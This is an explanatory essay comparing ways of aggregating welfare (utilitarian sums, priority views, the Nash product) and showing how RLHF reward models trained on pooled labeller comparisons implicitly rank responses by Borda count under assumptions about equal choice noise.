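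It can also be hard to tell whose gains to weight. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) considers how benefits pass from one market into others. For example, a faster train to a poor district may raise rents there, so landlords receive much of the gain. If an analyst applies the tenants' weight to the whole benefit, the result will overstate what the project does for the poor.

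Income is also a rough guide to how much a household benefits from an extra pound. Two households with the same income and the same number of adults and children get the same weight, even if someone in one of them is seriously ill. Illness might make an extra pound more valuable, because it pays for care, or less valuable, because the person can enjoy less. If it is less valuable, a sum that weights everyone's utility equally will favour the healthy household.

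## Equal weight and unequal outcomes

An equal-weight sum gives money to whoever gets the most utility from it. Take the earlier planner with £100 to divide between Ana and Ben, one of whom gets twice as much utility from money as the other, and suppose the planner knows that it is Ana. An income of x gives her a utility of 2√x and Ben a utility of √x. If Ana gets £a and Ben gets £b, an extra pound adds 1/√a to her utility and 1/(2√b) to his. The sum is largest when these are equal:

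1/√a = 1/(2√b), so a = 4b

Ana gets £80 and Ben gets £20, which gives them utilities of 17.9 and 4.5. To make them equally well off, the planner would have to give Ana £20 and Ben £80. Each would then have a utility of 8.9, and the total would fall from 22.4 to 17.9.

Each unit of utility counts the same in this calculation, whoever has it. The outcome is unequal because Ana gets more utility from money than Ben does. On equal incomes she would already have twice his utility, and maximizing the sum gives her four times his.

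### The argument for equal incomes

Utilitarians have nonetheless often argued for equal incomes because, as Pigou held, an extra pound does more for the poor. This argument depends on the equal-capacity assumption, or at least, as in Lerner's version, on the planner being unable to tell who is more sensitive. Once the planner knows that Ana is more sensitive than Ben, the same reasoning supports unequal incomes. If both have £50, an extra pound adds 0.14 to Ana's utility and 0.07 to Ben's, so the planner should transfer money from Ben to Ana.

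Parfit therefore does not count utilitarians who favour equal incomes as egalitarians. They value equality only as a means to larger benefits, and would support a transfer from poor to rich whenever the rich person gained more than the poor person lost.

Under a utilitarian objective, even people with identical utility functions should get equal incomes only if total income is fixed. Sen notes that when transfers change the total, they should stop once a further transfer would reduce the givers' utility by as much as it raised the recipients'. Suppose that Ana starts with £100 and Ben with nothing, both get utility √x from an income of x, and half of every pound taken from Ana is lost to administration and reduced work. The sum of their utilities is then largest when Ana has about £67 and Ben about £17.

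### People who gain little from resources

Sen's best-known objection has the same structure as the case of Ana and Ben. A disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximizing the sum of their utilities gives the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person, who already gets less utility from the same income, also receives less income.

Sen does not claim that this happens with every disability. The result depends on how the disability changes the value of an extra pound. Suppose Ben has the same capacity for enjoyment as Ana but must spend £20 on care before he can enjoy anything, so her utility is √a and his is √(b − 20). Maximising the sum gives Ana £40 and Ben £60, and each has a utility of about 6.3. Ben gets more than Ana here because money can make up for his disability, but he would get less if the disability reduced what he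 gained from each extra pound.

The objection also does not require always putting the worse-off person first. Sen argues that anyone who gives some weight to how badly off a person is, as well as to how much they would gain, has already rejected the utilitarian formula.

Utilitarians reply that the size of the gain should decide who gets help. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The doctor would treat the cancer patient under a rule that puts the worst-off first, but the otherwise healthy patient under a rule that maximizes total utility. Harsanyi thought that common sense supported treating the healthier patient, and that putting the worst-off first discriminates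 against people merely for being healthy, gifted or not poor.

Rawls answered that his principle applied to large-scale questions, not to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied that a country deciding which kinds of patient to treat first faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people.

The case is a strong objection to giving the worst-off absolute priority, but a weak one to Sen's position. If the healthy patient would gain forty years and the cancer patient six months, a rule could weight the cancer patient's gain up to eighty times as heavily and still favor the healthy patient, as Harsanyi does.

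### Utility monsters

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick gave an extreme version of the objection, imagining a utility monster that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism, he complained in a passage Chappell quotes in *Negative Utility Monsters*, seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to the monster. If Ana's utility is k√x and Ben's is √x, maximising the sum gives her k² pounds for every pound he gets. She gets £80 of the £100 when k is 2, and about £99 when k is 10.

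Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than anyone's we know, and that we cannot imagine such a life even dimly. This gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to the monster. But it does not answer Sen, whose case requires only that one person get twice as much utility as another from the same amount of money.

Chappell argues that we should reconsider Nozick's objection because our reaction can change if the monster starts in massive suffering. It may then seem right for others to make sacrifices to relieve it. However, someone who gives priority to the worse-off can accept both reactions, since on that view only the suffering monster is badly off enough to have a strong claim to help.

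A builder can also exclude utility monsters by choosing the unit. On the range scale, with incomes from 0 to 100, the utility functions 2√x and √x both become √x/10. Maximising the sum then gives Ana and Ben £50 each, because the range rule builds in the assumption of equal capacity.

### The separateness of persons

Maximizing total utility can impose a large loss on someone even when there are no utility monsters. If a thousand people each gain 0.06 and Ben loses 50, the total rises by 10. Rawls thought utilitarians accept such trades because they do not take seriously the distinction between persons. In a passage that *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* quotes, he said they take "the principle of rational choice for one man" and apply it to society. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid more pain later, so the person who suffers also benefits. But if Ana suffers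 so that Ben can avoid greater pain, nothing compensates her.

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, compare people in a utilitarian calculation to petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption. Adding up utilities discards information about who has each utility and how the utilities are distributed, and averaging doesn't restore it. But every rule that satisfies anonymity, including leximin, ignores who has each utility, so only the objection about distribution distinguishes summing from leximin.

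Rawls believed that his principle followed from Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi considered this a forced reading of Kant. He accepted that using someone's body or abilities for others' benefit may treat that person merely as a means, but he denied that this is true of refusing someone a drug they had no prior right to because another person needs it more. If it were, he argued, denying the drug to the person with the greater need would be an even clearer violation.

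Harsanyi also criticized the reasoning that Rawls attributed to people behind the veil of ignorance. Someone who judged every option by its worst possible result would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull, badly paid one in New York if there were even a tiny chance that the plane to Chicago would crash. Harsanyi argued that choosing a society this way amounts to treating it as almost certain that you will be the worst-off person.

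Both theories have trouble with saving for future generations. Frank Ramsey calculated in 1928 that a utilitarian society might have to save more than half its income, even though its descendants would probably be richer. Harsanyi agreed that this was unacceptable, but argued that the calculation overstates what later generations would gain, partly because new technology may make old investments useless. Rawls's principle has the opposite problem, since it forbids the present generation from saving anything for people who will be better off.

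### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarianism, which Parfit calls the Priority View, gives benefits more weight the worse off the recipient is. A prioritarian can still add across people, but first applies a function f that rises more and more slowly:

W = f(u_1) + f(u_2) + … + f(u_n)

Parfit says that utility has diminishing marginal moral importance, just as money has diminishing marginal utility. The Priority View does not specify how quickly that importance falls, so the builder has to choose f. The table shows how several rules would divide the £100 if Ana's utility is 2√x and Ben's is √x. It includes the Nash product, which multiplies people's utilities together.

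| Rule | Income (Ana, Ben) | Utility (Ana, Ben) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | £80, £20 | 17.9, 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Priority, f(u) = √u | £61, £39 | 15.7, 6.2 | 21.9 |
| Nash product | £50, £50 | 14.1, 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Priority, f(u) = −1/u | £39, £61 | 12.4, 7.8 | 20.3 |
| Worst-off rule | £20, £80 | 8.9, 8.9 | 17.9 |

A mild form of priority still gives Ana more money than Ben, so a prioritarian may accept part of what Sen objected to.

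Parfit distinguishes giving priority to the worse off from valuing equality. On the Priority View, benefits to Ben matter more because his life is going badly, not because it is going worse than Ana's, just as people at high altitudes would find it hard to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. The two views disagree about cases where equality would help nobody. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must say that a world where everyone is blind is in one way better than a world where only some people are. Temkin accepts this, but adds that blinding anyone would be wrong because equality is not all that matters. A prioritarian sees nothing good in making everyone blind.

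Priority requires more information than the sum does. The builder must compare both gains and levels, and even that may not be enough. P gives utilities of (10, 1), and Q gives (5, 5). If f is the square root, Q ranks higher, with a total of 4.5 against 4.2. Adding 20 to everyone's utilities preserves every comparison of gains and levels, but P then ranks higher, with 10.06 against 10. This version of priority therefore needs a meaningful zero. Setting f(u) = −e^(−u) removes that need, but the ranking then depends on the size of the unit.

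Giving priority to the worse off also has odd results under risk. Suppose a choice affects only Ana, who can have 5 units of well-being for certain or an even chance of 12 or nothing. The gamble gives her more expected well-being, 6 units against 5. A planner who maximises the expected square root of well-being still refuses it on her behalf, because it scores about 1.7 and the certain option scores about 2.2. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve based an argument against the Priority View on cases of this kind in 2009. In *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), Parfit objects to the principle that whatever improves people's prospects makes things better, which is essentially the Pareto condition for lotteries.

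### The Nash product

The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. It multiplies people's gains over a default option, which is what they get if they fail to agree:

N(x) = (u_1(x) − d_1) × (u_2(x) − d_2) × … × (u_n(x) − d_n)

Here d_i is person i's utility under the default. If P and Q are the options and both people get 0 by default, P scores 10 × 1 = 10 and Q scores 5 × 5 = 25. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles both scores, so Q still wins. *FairFRESH* (2026), which uses such rules to allocate food within a household, contrasts this with the other two rules. Scaling up one member's utilities can make the sum favour that person, while scaling them down can make the worst-off rule do so.

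A builder can therefore use the Nash product without comparing people's gains or levels, but has to choose a default. If Ana would have 4 without an agreement and Ben would have 0, P scores 6 × 1 = 6 and Q scores 1 × 5 = 5, so P wins. People who can do well on their own get more under this rule. Suppose Ana and Ben have £100 to share and each values every pound equally. If Ana walked away, she would get £40 and Ben would get nothing. Under the Nash product, she gets that £40 plus half of the remaining £60, so she ends up with £70 and Ben with £30. This may be a reasonable prediction of what they would agree to, but it is fair only if the default is fair.

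Ignoring scale also means ignoring need. Suppose Ana would gain 10 from a single dose of medicine and Ben would gain 1, and the planner can hold a lottery in which Ana wins with probability p. If neither gets anything by default, the product of their expected gains is

10p × (1 − p)

This product is largest when p is 1/2, even if Ana gains a thousand times as much as Ben. Maximizing the sum instead gives Ana the medicine with certainty. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which discusses a scheme for sharing resources, recommends the Nash product but suggests that random allocations like this may partly explain why the rule has received little attention.

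### Which compromise people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether people prefer the options selected by the sum or by the Nash product. They asked participants to advise a local health department on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. Each proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit, the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or else lengthen people's lives. Participants had to choose the "best compromise". In one example, the savings in dollars were:

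| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum selects the second proposal and the product selects the third.

Moore and colleagues recruited US adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 646 of 3,239 applicants passed a test on reading the study's charts. In the main experiment, 102 people in each of four groups answered questions about four scenarios. One group saw a chart in which area represented the sum, another saw a chart in which volume represented the product, a third saw both, and a fourth saw only the numbers. The next table shows the share of answers that matched each rule, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

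| Charts | Rules disagreed: chose product's option | Rules disagreed: chose sum's option | Rules agreed: chose the shared option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Participants preferred the option with the largest product even when the area chart made the larger sum easy to see. They did so again in a second set of scenarios, with values drawn from between 1 and 101. They also preferred the option with the largest product to the one selected by the worst-off rule. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the sum to the worst-off rule.

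The results show that most participants would give up some of the total to avoid leaving one group with almost nothing, but not that they think in terms of the Nash product. The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With these values, the two rules can strictly favor different options in only one kind of case, where maximizing the product gives every group 51 and maximizing the sum gives two groups 101 and the third 1. Someone who cared about equality, priority for the worst off or a minimum for everyone would also choose 51 for every group. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. For two of the penalty sizes they tried, it never favored a different option from the product, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

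A utilitarian might also choose the third proposal. The study treats dollars, minutes and years as utilities, but a participant may think that the first $50 saved does more good than the next $50. Moore and colleagues note that maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms. Anyone who thinks that utility rises with the logarithm of the saving will therefore favour the proposal with the largest product, even though they add up utilities with equal weights.

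Which proposal has the larger product also depends on counting savings from roughly zero. If every group's saving were $100 larger under each proposal, the second proposal would have the larger product as well as the larger sum, with a product of 4.08 million against 3.44 million for the third. Asking for the best "compromise" may also encourage people to look for something every group could accept, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal does the most good. Moore and colleagues mention other limits, including the American sample and the fully specified outcomes.

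*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an earlier experiment by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which people proposed ways to divide goods. In some problems with four goods and three recipients, about as many people proposed equal payoffs as proposed a division in which nobody would prefer someone else's goods. In one of these problems, the equal division was worse for at least one person and better for nobody than another possible division. Some people will apparently accept a loss that benefits nobody for the sake of equality. Maximizing either the sum or the Nash product would not lead to that choice.

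## What a reward model trained on pooled judgements adds up

The sum, the Nash product and the worst-off rule all start from people's utilities, but developers who train a language model on human feedback usually have only people's choices. They pool comparisons from many labellers and fit a single score for each response. No step explicitly adds anything up across people, but the scores still rank responses by a sum of quantities that are not utilities.

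### From choices to a trained model

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from labellers' choices between two responses, x and y, to the same prompt. The developer assumes that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the responses have scores r(x) and r(y), the chance that a labeller chooses x is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% and a gap of 3 gives 95.3%. Conversely, if labellers choose x with probability p, the gap between the scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds.

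The Bradley–Terry model allows a labeller's choices to be inconsistent. Suppose her impression of each response equals its utility plus a random error, and she chooses the response that impresses her more. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, her choices fit the model exactly.

To fit the scores, the developer looks for those that make the recorded choices most likely. The likelihood is the product of the chances of all the choices that labellers made. If they chose x in 73 comparisons out of 100, the likelihood is p^73 × (1 − p)^27. This is highest when p is 0.73, so the fitted gap is about 1. In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

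L = Σ ln(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

The sum is over comparisons, and it does not identify who made them. The function r is usually a neural network, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

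new probability of x ∝ original probability of x × e^(r(x)/β)

Suppose x and y start out equally probable, x scores 0.5 higher and β is 0.1. Training then makes x about 148 times as probable as y, because e^5 ≈ 148. Halpern and colleagues point out that errors that look minor in the scores can therefore have large effects on the trained model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It inverts the last formula and scores each response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability. The developer fits these implied scores to the comparisons using the same likelihood.

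### Why the scores follow Borda count

If all labellers had the same utilities and the same choice noise, enough comparisons would reveal those utilities, apart from their zero and unit. When labellers disagree about three or more responses, their pooled choices may not fit any single set of scores exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found this problem in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes contained cyclic patterns too large to be sampling error. Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention, but disagreement between voters could produce them too.

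The fitted scores are then a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, the share of comparisons that a response wins against the alternatives.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, changing a single score cannot make the data more likely. If the model predicted that x wins 50% of its comparisons and labellers chose it in 60%, raising r(x) would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, every response's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a response with a higher win rate has a higher score.

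Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked long before language models existed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO, whose implied scores also rank responses by Borda count. These results assume unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any response any score, so a real reward model only approximates Borda count.

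Borda count is itself a sum across people. Write B_i(x) for the share of comparisons in which labeller i would choose x. If all n labellers make the same number of comparisons, with pairs drawn in the same way, then

Borda(x) = (1/n) × (B_1(x) + B_2(x) + … + B_n(x))

Pooled training gives people equal weight under a normalisation that counts one percentage point of win rate as the same gain for everybody.

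For a labeller who never makes mistakes, B_i(x) is roughly the percentile of x in her own ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that if most responses have middling utility for her, percentiles change little at the extremes, so Borda count gives very strong preferences less weight than average utility would.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with two responses, x and y. For 90% of labellers, x has a utility of 0.5 and y has a utility of 1. For the other 10%, who find y offensive, x also has a utility of 0.5 but y has a utility of −10. The average utility of y is −0.1, so x is better by that measure. But labellers choose y in 56% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled judgements favours y. Lowering −10 to −1,000 would make almost no difference, because the offended labellers already reject y nearly every time.

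This can also be an advantage, because it prevents anyone from becoming a utility monster. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if labellers' departures from the average utility of each response are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting these conditions, but they are not met when a response that some people love and others hate is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable.

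### Three labellers

Borda count and a sum of individual scores can rank even two responses differently. Suppose Farah and Gus each choose x over y 73.1% of the time, while Hana chooses y over x 95% of the time.

| Labeller | Chooses x | Chooses y | Fitted gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.00 in favour of x |
| Gus | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.00 in favour of x |
| Hana | 5.0% | 95.0% | 2.94 in favour of y |
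| All three pooled | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0.02 in favour of x |

Pooling the choices makes x the winner with 50.4%. If the developer instead fits a separate score for each labeller and adds up the scores, y wins by 2.94 to 2.00.

Both methods give everyone equal weight. Pooling adds up distances from an even split, so Farah and Gus contribute 23.1 percentage points each, for a total of 46.2, slightly more than Hana's 45. Adding the fitted scores adds up log-odds instead. Going from 73.1% to 95% almost triples the log-odds but only about doubles the distance from 50%.

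### Choice noise as the common unit

It is tempting to call the 2.94 and the 2.00 the true utilities and to conclude that pooling gets the wrong answer. But the scores measure utility in units of choice noise. If τ_i is the choice noise of labeller i, the Bradley–Terry model for that person is

P_i(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i(x) − u_i(y))/τ_i))

The fitted gap is therefore the difference in utility divided by τ_i. Suppose Farah and Gus have a noise of 1. Hana's choices fit at least two descriptions equally well:

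- Her noise is also 1, and she prefers y by 2.94. The total then favours y, by 2.94 to 2.00.
- Her noise is 0.5, and she prefers y by 1.47. The total then favours x, by 2.00 to 1.47.

The result changes when Hana's noise is about 0.68. Nobody can tell from her choices whether her noise is above or below that figure, because the data would look the same whether she cared more or chose more consistently. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) states that, for choices of this kind, multiplying all the utilities by any positive number and dividing the accuracy of the choices by the same number leaves every probability unchanged.

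Collecting more comparisons does not show how strong one person's preferences are relative to another's. Kaufmann and Keim (2025) observe in *ResponseRank* that when someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, the choices do not show which preference is stronger. Repeating each choice many times would show this, provided the person is equally consistent about both pairs, but only for that person's own preferences.

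Developers who add individual scores, or who treat everyone's choices as following the same curve, are therefore assuming equal noise. Researchers often build this assumption into their models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, gives each labeller a separate utility function but the same noise parameter, τ, and then pools the choices. The assumption is harder to see in DPO. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that the setting usually called β combines the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model with the noise of the labellers, so a developer who chooses a single β also assumes that all labellers are equally noisy.

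This unit is a rescaled just-noticeable difference. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual threshold of 75% detection corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 units of noise. Adding up individual scores therefore gives the same ranking as Edgeworth's rule. It also has the same defect, because a labeller who notices every misplaced comma and consistently picks the tidier text counts for more than one who cares about the content but reads quickly.

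There is some evidence that people differ a lot in how noisy their judgements are. Xing analysed perceptual comparisons and found that some people's choices were six times as sensitive as others' to the same difference. If labellers of text varied as much, the most consistent would have six times the weight of the least consistent for the same gain in utility. Comparing texts is a different task, so the ratio could be smaller or larger.

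Noise can also vary between comparisons made by the same person. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A labeler might choose each of two medical answers half the time because they are equally good, or because she has not spotted a dangerous error in one of them. The fitted gap between their rewards is zero in both cases, even if she would care enormously about the error if she noticed it.

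Asking for ratings instead of comparisons does not supply a common unit. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across raters, and average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Adding raw ratings would give more influence to the people who use the ends of the scale. A developer could rescale everyone's ratings to the same range or variance, but would then have to defend that rule.

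### Which sums the data allow

Shirali and colleagues argue that average utility is nevertheless the right target. They divide people into types with different utility functions and call a way of combining these functions well defined if it gives the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the choices. Their Proposition 3.1 states that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums are well defined.

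The proof relies on the fact that choices depend only on differences in utility, so moving one person's zero point must not change the ranking. Sums pass this test, but the worst-off rule fails it, as does the Nash product if it multiplies raw utilities without subtracting a default.

d'Aspremont and Gevers reached the sum in a similar way from the assumption that only gains are comparable between people. Here the comparability of gains comes from the assumption that everybody's choices follow the same curve, which means equal noise. Without that assumption, someone could also halve Hana's utilities and her noise together. Her choices would stay the same, but the winner of the equal-weight sum would change from y to x. So from choices alone, the equal-weight sum is no better defined than the rules that Shirali and colleagues reject, unless people are equally noisy or the developer knows how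 their noise differs.

The proposition also leaves the weights open, and they can even be zero or negative because it does not include the Pareto condition. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because, they argue, unequal ones need "strong justifications" and are rare in practice. Like Sidgwick, they put the burden of proof on unequal weighting, and the same difficulty arises. If Hana is half as noisy as Farah, equal weights on their scores give each unit of Hana's utility twice the weight of Farah's. Later in the paper, they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

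### How far the two rankings diverge

If we assume equal noise, we can compare Borda count with average utility directly. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths. The last two columns show each length's average utility and the share of comparisons it wins when all pairs are equally common.

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average utility | Win rate |
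|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest win rate. The reason is almost the same as with Farah, Gus and Hana. When labellers compare medium with long, two groups prefer medium by 1 and the third prefers long by 3.

Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the medium summary, because it gives every group a utility of 1, while each of the others leaves two groups at 0. But that isn't why pooled training favours it. If the third group were indifferent between all three lengths, medium would win less often than either of the others, even though it would still best protect the worse-off of the first two groups.

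The researchers looked for such cases in real data, using surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle purchase, with answers from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or refused to say (7%), and estimated a utility function for each group from how often its members gave each answer.

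Borda count ranked C first, although every group had it second or third. Average utility ranked D first, which was the Republicans' favourite and the smallest group's second choice. But C no longer came first by Borda count when a fifth of the probability was moved from some answers to others, changing how often each answer served as an alternative.

The estimates treat each group as one noisy person. If 60% of Republicans answer D, the method models a typical Republican who would answer D 60% of the time, so it treats disagreement within the party as noise in one person's choices. The respondents were also answering about their own next car, not judging which answer would be best for everybody. The example therefore shows that the two formulas can give different results on realistic figures, but it doesn't establish that D would serve the respondents better than C.

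Shirali and colleagues chose this question because the rankings differed, and they report that the rankings agree for most of the survey questions. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, on comparisons by three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The resulting reward model matched average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO. Some of the mismatches come from imperfect training rather than pooling, so the figures do not isolate the effect of Borda count.

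### Weights that nobody chose

Unequal weights are less rare in practice than Shirali and colleagues suggest, because the way developers collect labels creates them. The loss function adds up comparisons, so a person who makes twice as many has twice the weight. If labeller i makes m_i of the M comparisons in a dataset, then

Borda(x) = Σ (m_i/M) × B_i(x)

The effect can change the result when opinion is evenly balanced. Suppose Hana makes 103 comparisons of x and y for every 100 that Farah and Gus each make. The pooled share for x then falls from 50.4% to just under 50%, and y wins. Hana may simply work faster or have more free time. A developer could prevent this by dividing each person's contribution to the loss by the number of comparisons that person made, but would need to record who made each comparison.

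A reward model gives no weight to people whose judgements are missing from its training data. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Most do not, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most users a little reading, but a poorer student may lose the chance to afford college. Recruiting a representative group of students would correct the sample. But if most of them were better off financially, the majority could still prevail, because pooled training takes little account of how much the grant matters to those who need it.

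The instructions given to labellers also act as weights. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, labellers had judged which response was more helpful and honest, and for the other half, which was less harmful. The researchers then tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, to see whether it scored a harmful response above a safe one. They also measured how often each model agreed with labellers about which of two responses was more helpful.

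| Comparisons used in training | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both sets has no information about which instruction a labeller was following, so it trades one aim off against the other. The relative weight of each aim depends partly on the proportions of the two kinds of comparison. A developer who buys more helpfulness comparisons because they are cheaper would probably give helpfulness more weight.

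The choice of which responses to compare matters even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses:

| Response | First group | Second group | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose x and y are equally common and z makes up 2% of the responses that labellers see. Pooled training then ranks y above x, but if z rises to 4%, it ranks x above y. In direct comparisons, y beats x 50.2% of the time. But x beats z 57.5% of the time, while y beats z only 52.0% of the time, so every additional comparison with z raises x relative to y. Nobody's preferences have changed, and z has the lowest average utility of the three.

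This could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often phrase the same answer in many ways. If the model that writes the responses paraphrases z twice as often, z appears in a larger share of the comparisons. Developers can remove exact copies, but it is harder to decide when two similar answers should count as one. The range and variance rules raised the same problem of how to divide possibilities into options.

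In the same example, with all three responses equally common, doubling everyone's choice noise moves y from below x to above it in the pooled ranking. So even noise that is the same for everybody can change this ranking, although it doesn't affect average utility.

Some developers also combine labels before they fit any scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice. Training on these majority labels follows a different rule, named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. With enough labels from Farah, Gus and Hana, the 50.4% for x counts the same as if all three had preferred it. The losing side has no influence on that comparison, even if it is almost half of the labellers.

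A forced choice between two responses can hide agreement as well. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Three people judged each prompt. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the three accepted two or more of the same responses. An objective that keeps only the most popular response discards the other responses they accepted. For example, 1957 and 1963 can both be good answers to a question about Malaysia's independence, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963.

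The 79% shows that people often find several responses acceptable, but it is weak evidence that the extra responses reflect distinct cultural views. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one response with majority support. A reward model also scores every response, so a close second can keep a score near the winner's. That information is lost if the developer records only the winner, or trains the language model so hard that small gaps in scores become large gaps in probability.

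### What developers disclose

To calculate how much weight a reward model gives each person's preferences, an outsider would need to know how many comparisons each labeller made, how the developer recruited the labellers, which responses they saw and what happened when they disagreed, but little of this is public.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell to about 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects on which companies revealed least. Developers can earn points by naming their five largest sources of new human-generated data, publishing the instructions they give to the people who produce it, and saying where these people live and how they are paid. This information would help an outsider judge who has influence. But no indicator covers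 how many labels each person provides or how a developer combines conflicting judgements, so a company could get full marks without revealing either.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data. This includes high-level summaries of the datasets, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). The trade publication PYMNTS found that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic list human-generated data as a general category without identifying any specific dataset or source.

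Research on the labour itself is also scarce. A review by the non-profit Partnership on AI covering 2025 and 2026 found that providers had published no research on risks related to worker abuse or labour sourcing.

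## Recovering average utility from people's choices

Pooled choices show how often a response wins but not how much people prefer it, so a developer who wants average utility needs more information. Farah, Gus and Hana are a test case for methods meant to supply it. Farah and Gus each prefer x by 1.00 in units of choice noise, and Hana prefers y by 2.94. If their choices are equally noisy, average utility favours y, but x wins 50.4% of their pooled comparisons.

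### Asking the same person again

One comparison per person is not enough to recover average utility, even with an unlimited number of people. If each person answers once, a large population with equal numbers of people like Farah, Gus and Hana produces the same data as one in which everybody chooses x 50.4% of the time. But average utility favours y in the first population and x in the second. Asking everyone twice would distinguish the two, because people in the first population would repeat their answers more often.

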